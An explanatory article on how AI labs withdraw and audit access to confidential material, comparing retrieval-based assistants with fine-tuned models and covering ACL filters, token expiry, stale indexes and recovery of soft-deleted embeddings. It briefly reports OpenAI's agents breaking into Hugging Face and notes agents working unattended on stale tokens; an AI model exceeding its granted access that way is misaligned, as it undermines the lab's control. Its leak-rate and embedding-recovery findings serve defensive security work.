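# Withdrawing and auditing access to an AI lab's secrets: documents a model looks up versus knowledge in its weights

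## What has to be withdrawn when someone should no longer know a lab's secrets?

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop large AI models, keep unpublished much of the information that makes one lab's models better than another's. This includes a model's internal design, the data used to train it, failed experiments, and the test scores of models still in development. Researchers need much of this information to do their work. Labs also give researchers AI assistants built on language models (models that generate text), and an assistant must draw on the same confidential material to help with internal research.

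A lab can give an AI assistant access to its documents in two ways. The assistant can search them each time somebody asks a question, or the lab can train the model on them beforehand, so that their contents become part of the model. Users may hardly notice the difference day to day. It matters when a researcher changes teams or resigns, when the lab closes off a project, or when the lab decides that the assistant should no longer handle some subject, because the lab then has to withdraw knowledge it has shared. What it has to withdraw depends on where the knowledge is by then, which may be a file, a search index, a model, somebody's laptop or somebody's memory.

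### Looking documents up and training on them

Retrieval means searching a document store when a user asks a question and adding the passages found to the model's prompt, the text from which the model generates its reply. Software first cuts every document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and enters them in a searchable index. For each passage, the index usually holds an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the passage's meaning. A separate, smaller model computes the embeddings so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

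Suppose a researcher types "why did we halve the learning rate in March?" The software computes an embedding of the question and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b, treated as arrows:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two arrows. A value near 1 means the passages are about much the same thing, and a value near 0 means they have little to do with each other. The software puts the closest ten or twenty passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them without any change to its weights.

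Training on the documents changes the model. Its weights are the numbers inside it that training sets, and they store whatever it has learned; a large model has billions of them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents or examples. At each step the software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

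new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. After many such steps, the model can often reproduce facts from the documents when its prompt contains only the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, all the documents change the same weights, so no weight belongs to document 217 alone. The lab can keep a list of the files it trained on, but it cannot recover that list from the weights.

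Companies fine-tune models because some know-how is hard to convey by lookup. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business software company whose proprietary Type System does not appear in public training data. On the company's internal coding evaluation, retrieval alone produced a pass rate of 11 percent. Agents and tools brought the strongest general models to around 60 percent, but responses took roughly two minutes. C3 AI reported these figures itself and has an interest in them because it fine-tunes its own models. Lorica still recommends retrieval for information that is too large to put into weights or that changes, and a person's permission to know something can change overnight.

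### Permission and record

Need-to-know is the rule that a person or system may see only the information its current task requires. The rule is demanding because every change of task should end some access as well as start some. An access control list, or ACL, is attached to a document and names the people, groups or programs that may read it. When someone tries to open the document, the software checks the list and refuses anyone not on it.

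Revoking access to a single document usually means deleting a person's name from its access control list (ACL) or removing them from a group on that list. An audit trail records who read the document and when. An ACL can't replace it, because the current list doesn't show who had access last March, and even a full history of the list shows only who could have read the document. In a large company, that may be several hundred people when only nine actually read it.

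### A lab with three projects

Suppose a lab has three projects, A, B and C, each with 300 confidential documents (experiment reports, design notes, minutes and tables of results). Forty people use the lab's research assistant, which the lab has built in two versions. The lookup version retrieves passages from an index of all 900 documents. The other version, which the lab fine-tuned on the same documents, answers from its weights without searching.

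Systems like the lookup version are in use. OpenAI has an internal AI tool that can find company documentation, and an engineer now facing federal charges allegedly used it to learn about executives' travel, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express. The fine-tuned version is hypothetical, included for comparison, and does not describe any particular lab's system.

Now three things happen.

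Dana, a researcher, moves from project A to project B. She should gain access to B's 300 documents and lose access to A's. Her former teammates keep their access to A's documents and continue to ask the assistant about the project.

Later the lab closes project C to all but five people. If all forty could read its 300 documents until then, the lab has to withdraw 300 permissions from each of 35 people, or 10,500 in total. A lab that manages its readers in groups can do this by editing one group. The documents stay in use because the remaining five people still need them.

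Finally, the assistant itself loses its clearance for project B, perhaps because the lab has decided that B is too sensitive for any shared system. Staff keep their access, so Dana can still read B's documents, but the assistant must stop using them.

The lab can remove Dana from the ACLs on the 300 files in a minute, but it also has to stop the assistant from answering her questions about A while it still answers her old teammates' questions. The lookup version uses separate passages, each from a document with an ACL. The fine-tuned version has one set of weights for all forty people, so it can generate anything about A for Dana that it can generate for the others.

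The assistant's weights are the nearest thing it has to a memory, and they still carry its training on B after it loses its clearance for B. Unlike Dana's memory, the weights belong to the lab, so the lab could go back to a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. That would remove the training on B, but also the training on A and C.

### What revocation cannot reach

Removing Dana's name from project A's ACL only blocks future attempts to open its files. She may already have downloaded forty of A's documents, pasted a table into her own notes and kept six months of conversations with the assistant, some of which quote A's documents at length. The lab can search the laptops it issued, but it has much less power over a photograph on a private phone. Some of A's information has probably also spread within the lab. For example, a planning note in project B that cites a result from A carries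 B's ACL, so Dana is permitted to read that result in her new team.

Closing an employee's account does not remove copies they have already taken, and those copies can be extensive. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, The Indian Express reported.

People remember far less than documents can hold, but much of what labs guard is short. A researcher who has forgotten every table in project A may still remember that one approach worked and another wasted a year, and those facts may be the valuable part for a competitor.

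Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR said some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

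Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic could decide what METR's researchers published about the evidence, but they had already seen it, and Anthropic had no comparable way to make them forget it.

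To protect secrets that people already know, a lab can rely on contracts and the threat of prosecution. An audit trail of past access also helps the lab identify which secrets those are, so it remains useful after access ends. Suppose a result from project C turns up in a rival's work. Without a trail, all forty people who had access are suspects, but if the trail shows that only twelve of them opened the relevant documents, the lab can question those twelve and the other 28 have evidence in their defence. When someone resigns, the trail also helps the lab judge which of its plans a future competitor may already know. It doesn't show whether people understood the documents they opened, or what they learned in conversation.

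A dispute at OpenAI illustrates how such an inquiry can go when much of the evidence is outside the company's systems. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times (October 2026), describes how OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, the company fired all three, saying they had violated clear policies for handling sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and messages that no longer exist can't be used to check their account. They also say that nobody explained to them in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. The outside researcher denies leaking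 to the press.

One of the three, Jasmine Wang, said the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked nearly a year earlier for that access to be removed, but nobody removed it, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't have a problem with the access itself." If Wang's account is right, nobody carried out the revocation she had requested, and that left her exposed. An access log would not help much here either, because it would record a mistaken reading and a deliberate one in the same way, and her permission would look valid in both cases.

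### How widely labs share

Dana could not see project B while she worked on A, but not every lab has separated projects this way. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. According to the report in The Indian Express, this was because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat program.

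OpenAI did not deny that the monorepo exists, but said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo excludes its model weights and some of its code. The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has reason to play the matter down, so it is uncertain how much a typical engineer can see today. OpenAI and one source both say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

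The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have helped protect its secrets, since few people would wade through it looking for one. AI agents can now search that much material, so broad read access exposes more when an assistant has it. At a lab with such an assistant, Dana could ask for a summary of a project whose files she would never have found by hand.

Labs share this freely partly because the field grew out of academia, and because an open research culture attracts staff and helps ideas spread between teams. Competition is another reason. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Need-to-know rules slow people down, and a researcher who cannot see another team's failed experiments may well repeat them.

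An intruder with one employee's account can read whatever that employee can. In 2023 a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and the company said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. A startup called Cathedral Systems said in late October that it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as business contact information and basic user account records. OpenAI has begun to tighten its controls, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

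Labs are trying to narrow access for their own staff while opening it to outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", separately from the study of research speed, which began earlier. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture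 (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that architectures have a high risk of leaking, Hindustan Times reported.

These terms limit what METR's staff can see and what METR can publish. The exceptions keep some information, such as the architecture, from the staff, so Anthropic never has to withdraw it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may criticise those redactions in public, so long as it does not reveal what they hide. Neither limit removes what the six people learn from the material they do see.

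However, withholding information can make a model's risks harder to assess. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had been warning about new architectures that might make a model's reasoning harder for humans to follow. An evaluator who isn't allowed to see the architecture would struggle to judge that warning. A person familiar with earlier dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters, as CNA reported, that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. A need-to-know rule doesn't settle such a case, because the evaluator may need the information the lab most wants to keep secret.

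OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they get model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), source code, training data and technical documentation, and can talk with the researchers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi objects that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

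OpenAI will face this problem with Apollo, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo may not publish information that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. When the six leave, OpenAI can close their accounts and collect any hardware it lent them. Its record of what they learned will be only as good as the logs it kept while they were there, and the conversations with employees will be the hardest part to reconstruct.

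## How is access withdrawn when the assistant looks documents up?

When an assistant looks documents up, the search index can store a copy of each document's access control list (ACL) with every passage from that document. The lab can then withdraw a person's access by changing what the search returns to that person. Labs publish little about how they do this, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) describe search products that work this way for office files, and a lab's assistant would need much the same parts.

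### One lookup, step by step

Suppose Dana has moved to project B and asks the assistant why the team on her old project halved the learning rate in March. When she signed in that morning, the lab's sign-in service issued her an access token, a signed piece of data that identifies her to other software and expires after a set time. The assistant sends her question and the token to the search service. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes what one commercial product does next.

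The search service first checks that the assistant may search the index at all. It then reads Dana's user ID from the token and asks the company's directory, the central list of accounts and groups, which groups she belongs to. From her ID and her groups it builds a filter and adds it to the search. If U(p) and G(p) are the users and groups on the ACL of a passage p, Dana may see the passage when

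Dana ∈ U(p), or at least one of Dana's groups ∈ G(p)

A user needs to match only one entry on a file's access list to have access. If somebody once added Dana to a file by name, perhaps because she wrote it, she can still access that file after being removed from the project A group. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a stricter rule for Amazon's equivalent product, where an ACL can also list people to refuse, and a refusal always overrides a permission. An administrator could use a refusal to block one person whose other groups would still give her access.

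The service ranks the permitted passages by their closeness to the question, and the assistant copies the top ten or so into the prompt before the model generates anything. The model takes no part in the permission decision. According to AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for feeding retrieved text to a language model), it shouldn't, because a model doesn't check permissions while it generates a reply. AWS therefore advises companies to assume that anything in the prompt could reach the user. If the prompt included an instruction not to discuss project A with Dana, the model might not follow it.

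Much depends on what the software does when a step fails. If the assistant doesn't send Dana's token, Microsoft's service now returns only documents that are open to everyone. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document in that situation, so an application that made this mistake could have shown her the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. When Microsoft's service can't work out a user's permissions, it returns an error and no results. AWS withholds the affected documents, and its *Document-level access controls* warns that a wrongly configured system may return fewer results with no error message. Withholding documents is the safer way to fail, although staff may mistake a permission fault for a lack of documents.

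### Filtering before or after the search

The software can apply the filter before or after it ranks the passages. Filtering afterwards is easier to add to an existing index, because the search runs over everything and the software then drops what the user isn't allowed to read. But the ten passages closest to Dana's question probably all come from project A. Dropping them would leave no passages in her prompt, even if a useful one from project B ranks eleventh.

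The usual remedy is to fetch more than the prompt needs. Say the prompt needs k passages and the search fetches α times as many, of which a share h is off limits. The user is left with αk(1 − h) passages, and this is fewer than k whenever

h > 1 − 1/α

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of how to hide suspect documents in an index that constantly takes in new material, uses this condition. If the lab's software fetches thirty passages to fill ten places, α is 3, and Dana's prompt runs short when more than twenty of the thirty are off limits. She can read a third of the lab's documents, so a question that favours no project would turn up about twenty forbidden passages, which is the limit. Any question that leans towards A or C would exceed it. Documents from one project resemble each other, so forbidden passages tend to arrive together, and the average share is a poor guide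 to the worst questions.

*CHSR-RRF* (2026) found this collapse in a system that searches school curriculum material. About 76 percent of the unfiltered results fell outside the part of the curriculum that the question allowed, and removing them after the search left the lists empty or nearly empty. When the software restricted the search beforehand, the lists were full. Nothing in that experiment was secret, but the same arithmetic applies to secret documents. If 76 percent of the results were off limits, a lab that filtered after searching would have to fetch more than four times as many passages as it needs.

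Filtering before the search can cause problems in very large indexes, which use approximate search to find close embeddings without comparing the question with every one. Some link each embedding to its neighbours and follow the links towards the question, while others group the embeddings into clusters and search only the nearest few. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites work showing that filters disrupt the recall of such indexes, meaning the share of the closest passages that the search finds. According to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), filtering after the search is often fast but can also return incomplete results, especially in linked indexes, which keep a limited queue of candidates. Clustered indexes can compensate by searching more clusters.

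The example lab can ignore most of this. At twenty passages per document, Dana's 300 documents come to 6,000 passages, and a computer can compare her question with all of them almost instantly. Approximate search becomes necessary with millions of passages, which a lab might well have if it indexed its whole code repository and chat history.

The case for checking permissions early is stronger for leakage. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that, with no permission check, search in a system shared by several customers leaked other customers' data in 98 to 100 percent of probes. A similarity search returns whatever is similar, whoever owns it. Fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries in an experiment by Namboothiri, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include in *Protection Is Not One Event*, their survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval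 systems. A working filter should still remove that text before it reaches the prompt, so the figure probably measures how often the filter is the last barrier rather than how often users read secrets.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the objection in those terms. By the time the filter runs, the store has already released the forbidden passage, and if the filter fails, nothing else keeps the passage from the model. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated that failure with the kind of bug that occurs in application code, and 2 of 1,000 queries leaked. With the same rule built into the database, none did. The difference is small and the rate depends on the simulated bugs, so the result is weak evidence for how often real systems leak. At that rate, though, forty researchers who each asked 25 questions a day would see two leaks daily.

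All these filters compare exact IDs. Some researchers have tried software that infers from language what a person should see, and it does worse. Liu and colleagues report that one such system, ARBITER, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how many of its decisions were right and how many cases it missed) of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. In another study, the recall of filters for confidential company material fell to 74.35 percent when the questions left out the project's name, as Dana's question about the learning rate does.

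Liu and colleagues are wary of the 118 papers they surveyed. In 108 of them, the researchers reported that their defence worked, and nearly all had tested it themselves, using attacks they had built. Only 16 papers considered an authorised user as the potential attacker, which is the case a lab faces when an employee is about to lose some of their access.

### Permissions that were too wide from the start

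A permission filter can only enforce the ACLs that documents already have. If somebody in a hurry shares a planning document from project C with a company-wide ACL, the assistant will quote it to all forty researchers, and every check will pass. At OpenAI, a permission filter on the assistant would have withheld very little of the widely readable monorepo that Reuters' sources described.

The nearest measurement in the survey by Liu and colleagues is a test by Thornton, who randomly corrupted the labels on 5 to 10 percent of documents and found that filters on one kind of retrieval system became vulnerable again. In the example lab, that would be 45 to 90 documents. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, however. One wrong folder setting exposes everything in that folder, which could be the most important one.

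The worked example in AWS's post on authorisation shows how easily this happens. An imaginary company keeps files for projects A, B and C in one folder, and the marketing team has a grant to read the whole folder. Project B is a review of staff pay, which marketing should not see. A check against the grants alone would approve project B's files for anyone in marketing. Only an extra search filter, based on a "highly confidential" label, keeps those files out of marketing's results. AWS's instructions mistakenly put project B's label on project C's files in one place.

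Copying ACLs into an index can also lose detail. Microsoft requires each passage to carry its own copy of its document's ACL. Its service handles up to 32 ACL entries per file from one kind of storage and up to 1,000 from SharePoint, its document-sharing system, and may not enforce entries beyond those limits. AWS doesn't let a customer switch on ACLs for a data source created without them, so a lab that started with an open index and later became stricter would have to set up the source again.

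Administrators can look for these faults before staff find them. Microsoft offers a search that ignores permissions, which lets an administrator compare the full index with what a particular person would see. Running that comparison for Dana just after her move would be the most direct test of whether the lab has withdrawn her access to project A.

### How long a withdrawal takes

A filter inside the index depends on copies of the ACLs, which go out of date. In Microsoft's product, a program called an indexer copies documents and their ACLs into the index. If the permissions on a single SharePoint file change, the indexer picks up the change on its next successful run. It does not pick up changes to permissions that files inherit from a folder or site. Until an administrator requests a fresh copy, "the index serves stale ACL data", according to Microsoft. In versions before May 2026, the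 indexer copied each item's ACL only once, when it first indexed the item.

Google Cloud lets customers choose how often Gemini Enterprise refreshes its data. Identity data, which records who belongs to which group, can refresh every 30 minutes or as rarely as every seven days. The routine refresh, which runs every three hours by default, brings in new and changed documents but doesn't update identity data or remove deleted documents. So a company's index could contain documents added that day while its group records are up to a week old.

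AWS handles stale copies of permissions by filtering the index with the copied ACLs, then checking live with the original system whether the user may still read each passage found. This works for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence, but not for files in Amazon S3, where the customer supplies the permission list and there is no live system to check. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes the trade-off between the two methods. Checking the authoritative record hides a withdrawn item quickly but can leave too few results, while filtering in the index avoids short lists but can lag. Using both suits a lab well, because the later check has to remove only the documents whose permissions changed since the last refresh.

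Even a live check can rely on saved permissions. In AWS's pattern for S3 files, the application fetches a list of the locations that Bob, a fictional salesman, may read. It reuses that list for each question until it requests a new one or his token expires.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when a change in group membership takes effect. According to one page, the search service fetches a user's groups when the question arrives, but according to Microsoft's overview of document-level access, group changes take effect only after the index is refreshed. A lab using the product would have to test which is correct. Microsoft also says that a group change in the directory can take up to a day to reach services such as SharePoint, which adds a further delay.

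A token can also keep working after its holder loses the rights it was based on. A standard Microsoft access token lasts an hour. Under continuous access evaluation, the sign-in service tells other services about urgent events, so they don't have to wait for a token to expire, and tokens can last up to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that the longer lifetime isn't necessarily a good thing. The urgent events include a disabled account and a changed password, but not a change of group. When someone resigns, a lab can therefore cut off their access within minutes, but a researcher who moves teams may keep her old access for a day unless an administrator also revokes her sessions.

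| Change | Documented delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled | Near real time, at most about 15 minutes | Microsoft |
| Group membership changed in the directory | Up to one day; immediate if an administrator revokes the user's sessions | Microsoft |
| Permissions changed on one SharePoint file | Next successful indexer run | Microsoft |
| Permissions changed on a folder or site | No automatic update; needs a manual refresh | Microsoft |
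| A user's access to a SharePoint file, with a live check | Typically about two minutes | AWS |
| Group data copied from another system | 30 minutes to seven days, as the customer chooses | Google Cloud |

A lab can avoid copied ACLs by leaving the documents in their original system. Google Cloud and Microsoft both offer a mode in which the assistant searches that system directly, so the system's current permissions apply. Google warns that search quality may be lower.

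### Whose rights the assistant uses

When the assistant passes on Dana's token, it searches with her rights. Other assistants use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so every question runs with the same rights no matter who asks it. In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a thread on Google's discussion forum, a customer complained that a test user with limited access to a database could read it through Google's assistant. According to a reply, the assistant used its own service account, so the user's limits did not apply. This is a single thread, but under the design it describes, the lab could remove Dana from every ACL in project A when she moved, and the assistant would still read A's documents on her behalf.

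Standing rights do make it simple to withdraw the assistant's own clearance, since the lab has a single account to edit. With user rights, this becomes the hard part. An assistant that acts as Dana can read whatever Dana can, and nothing on project B's ACLs distinguishes a search by Dana from a search by the assistant for Dana. The lab needs two permissions that must both hold:

what the assistant may read for Dana = what Dana may read ∩ what the assistant may read

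Microsoft's service partly does this, because it requires both a role for the application and an identity for the user. But the application's role covers a whole index, so a lab that wanted to withdraw the assistant's access to one project would need to keep that project in a separate index.

Some standing permissions remain in either design. The program that fills the index has to read all three projects, and AWS's live check also runs on the application's own permissions. A law-firm article on Mondaq, prompted by OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July, recommends working out what an AI system could reach if it used every permission it holds, including shared credentials and linked storage. The article also advises read-only access where that is enough, because an agent that can change access rights or send files out could undo a withdrawal.

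Agents can also work for hours without anyone watching. If Dana started one on Monday and left project A on Tuesday, it might keep searching the project with her old token. According to a Microsoft post of August 2026, described in Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), a service can now immediately refuse the token of a program that has its own account, instead of waiting the usual 60 to 90 minutes for it to expire.

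Neither kind of rights affects text already in a prompt. The permission check runs when the assistant searches, so a chat that Dana opened before her move still contains the passages from project A that it found then. If she asks follow-up questions, the model will answer from the conversation without a new search. Microsoft documents a similar gap in Office: a person who loses her rights while editing a document with others may keep access until she closes it. To finish the withdrawal, the lab has to end Dana's open chats. It also has to deal separately with saved transcripts and the long-term memory that some agents keep. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that two of five agent-memory systems still returned a revoked record first in all 81 scenarios.

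Replacing the language model is simpler, because the index, the ACLs and the groups stay in place. The old model retains none of the documents, provided that nobody trained it on them or on the chats. But the access rights belong to the application's account, so the new model gets them immediately, even if it comes from an outside supplier or has had little testing. A lab that wants to clear particular models for particular projects has to give each model its own account. Replacing the embedding model means recomputing the entire index, because embeddings from different models can't be compared.

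### Separate libraries in defence use

Some US defence and intelligence users have separate document libraries, each holding the material for a particular set of tasks, instead of one shared index with a filter. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), published in Fortune, describes how vendors set these systems up. An analyst who works on Iraq might ask for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of classified reports that she has clearance for and passes the relevant details to a commercial model running on secure servers, which writes the answer. Many systems are set to erase questions and answers when the session ends, so they aren't available for later training or to an investigator.

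If the same analyst asked about covert sources in China, the system could not answer, because her library contains no documents about them and the commercial model was not trained on any. Both conditions matter, because limiting her library would not keep information from her if it were already in the model's weights.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." Agencies limit what each person can see so that one person, or one leak, can reveal only so much. An analyst working on Iraq could ask such an assistant for the real names of covert sources in Asia. Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for assistants to look up, so he benefits if agencies accept the argument. His argument still seems right for any assistant that answers everyone from the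 same body of knowledge, whether that knowledge is in the weights or in an index without a working filter.

That argument is weaker against a shared index that checks each user's rights, where the company must either trust a filter to work on every query or take on the extra work of separate stores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates separate stores as the strongest isolation because a search can't cross between them, but the company has to duplicate shared documents and merge results for people who work across boundaries. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told Fortune that an assistant with too little material can't do its job, while one with enough "knows too much." For a lab, this trade-off probably means separate indexes for a few very sensitive projects and a filtered index for the rest.

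It is hard to say how many defence users have such libraries. German reported that 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, a supplier whose users can draw answers from their own restricted data, but did not say how many of those teams handle classified files. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own assistant, had more than a million users by then, but it could be used only for unclassified work and could not search top-secret databases.

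### The lab's three events

For Dana's move, whoever manages the lab's directory removes her from the project A group and adds her to the group for B. Nobody has to edit the ACLs on A's 300 documents, because they name the group and not its members, and her old teammates keep their access. If the search looks up groups live, A may disappear from her results within minutes, but it is safer to plan for Microsoft's figure of up to a day for group changes. If the search uses a copied list of groups, A stays in her results until the next refresh. The administrator should therefore revoke her sessions on the same day, and whoever runs the assistant should close her chats and stop any agents she left running. Someone also has to check that she has lost access to A, because nobody is likely to complain if that takes too long.

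Closing project C is easier to get wrong. If the lab removes 35 people from a group, the change follows the same route as Dana's. But a project lead would naturally change the permissions on the project's folder instead. Those 35 people would immediately lose access to the files, and the lead would reasonably think the job was done. In a system like Microsoft's, the copied ACLs in the index would stay as they were, so the assistant could go on quoting project C to all 35. This could continue until someone who manages the search service ordered a refresh, a step the lead may not know about. A live check like AWS's would close the gap in a couple of minutes.

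The lab wants to withdraw the assistant's clearance for project B but keep the staff's, so changing the ACLs would be the wrong remedy. If B has its own index, an administrator can remove the assistant's role on that index in one step, and any token the assistant already holds should stop working within an hour or so. If all three projects share an index, the administrator can add a rule that excludes project B from every search. That takes minutes, but B's text remains in the index, and the assistant would regain access to it if a later software update dropped the rule. The lab could also delete B's passages from the index, which is safer provided the deletion actually removes the text.

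## Is a document gone once it has been deleted from the index?

A deleted document often isn't gone, at least not right away. When somebody deletes a passage from a search index, most software only marks the entry as deleted and skips it in later searches, which is called soft deletion. The assistant can no longer quote the passage, but the passage's embedding stays in a file on disk until a later clean-up, which may happen within minutes or never. Researchers have recovered partly readable text from such leftover embeddings.

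### Why software marks entries instead of removing them

Soft deletion is common because large indexes are hard to take apart. The most widely used design is a kind of linked index called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, set out how the software builds such an index one passage at a time. For each new passage it draws a random top layer:

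layer = −ln(u) / ln(M), rounded down

u is a random number between 0 and 1, and M is the number of links a new passage gets on each layer. With M = 16, every passage is in layer 0, about one in 16 also reaches layer 1, and about one in 256 reaches layer 2. The example lab's 900 documents make 18,000 passages, so layer 1 would hold about 1,125 of them, layer 2 about 70 and layer 3 about four.

The software then looks for the new passage's place, starting at a fixed point in the top layer, where the few passages lie far apart. It moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the new embedding until no neighbour is closer, then goes down a layer and continues. It adds two-way links between the new passage and up to 16 others in each layer from the passage's own top layer down. It prefers neighbours that lie in different directions so that separate groups of passages stay connected. If a neighbour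 now has too many links, the software cuts some of them. Searches move down through the layers in the same way, so the work they take grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages.

Removing a passage breaks every route that ran through it. Some of its neighbours' older links were removed to make room for it, and deleting the passage doesn't restore them. Those earlier removals also left some links running one way only, so the deleted passage's own list doesn't show every passage that points to it, and finding them all requires scanning the whole graph. According to *MERIT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to remove entries, methods that estimate the incoming links instead of scanning miss some, and the leftover links waste search effort.

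*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared marking with two kinds of real removal. One test kept 500,000 embeddings in an HNSW index and, in each round, deleted 100,000 and added 100,000 new ones. Marking was the fastest method, but searches became less accurate with every round. Removing the embeddings and their links without repairing the graph also reduced accuracy, although the loss levelled off. Rebuilding the graph from the remaining data restored accuracy but took a lot of computation. To meet the paper's target of having the closest embedding among the first ten results 84 percent of the time, the index could take only one round of marking before it needed a rebuild.

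Operators usually mark entries as deleted first and remove them later. The system in *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) removes marked entries once they pass a threshold, such as 1 percent of the data. Other systems repair the index on a fixed schedule, and the folk rule is "rebuild every X%", according to *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026). The first version of that paper claimed that watching for a drop in accuracy would time the repairs better, but the corrected version withdraws the claim.

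A threshold suits search quality but not secrecy. One percent of the lab's 18,000 passages is 180 passages, or nine documents. Deleting all of project C would pass the threshold many times over, but deleting a single sensitive memo would mark only twenty passages, too few to reach it. In hnswlib, an open-source HNSW library, an operator can also let new entries overwrite marked ones, according to yurymalkov's *Change cosine similarity to distance in README*. How long a deleted embedding lasts may then depend on how many documents people add afterwards.

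### What researchers recovered from the files

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested how much data remains in storage after soft deletion. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into each of three systems that use HNSW and treated 10 percent of the records as deleted.

In ChromaDB, a popular open-source database for embeddings, normal search returned none of the 500 deleted records. But the database's files had not shrunk, and the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from those files, practically identical to the originals.

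The evidence from the other two systems is weaker. The researchers used a type of index in FAISS, a search library, that has no delete function and returns an error if anyone tries to delete a record, so the "deleted" records had never been removed. They couldn't read the files of Weaviate, another database, directly, and inferred that its embeddings survived because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. However, Weaviate's *vector index* documentation describes a regular clean-up of deleted entries. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a thread on the company's forum, a user posted a log of a clean-up that had cleared 162,375 deletion markers in 45 seconds without freeing any disk space. Disk use is therefore weak evidence of whether the embeddings are gone.

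Chakraborttii and colleagues then used an existing model that generates text to match a given embedding. They scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the original wording from 0 to 1. The Wikipedia reconstructions averaged 0.207. Text reconstructed from embeddings swamped with random noise still scored about 0.073, because fluent English shares some words with almost any text, so only part of the 0.207 reflects recovered content. The model recovered names and places better than sentences. In 98 biographical records of living people, it recovered 25.5 percent of the personal names and 46.4 percent of the places.

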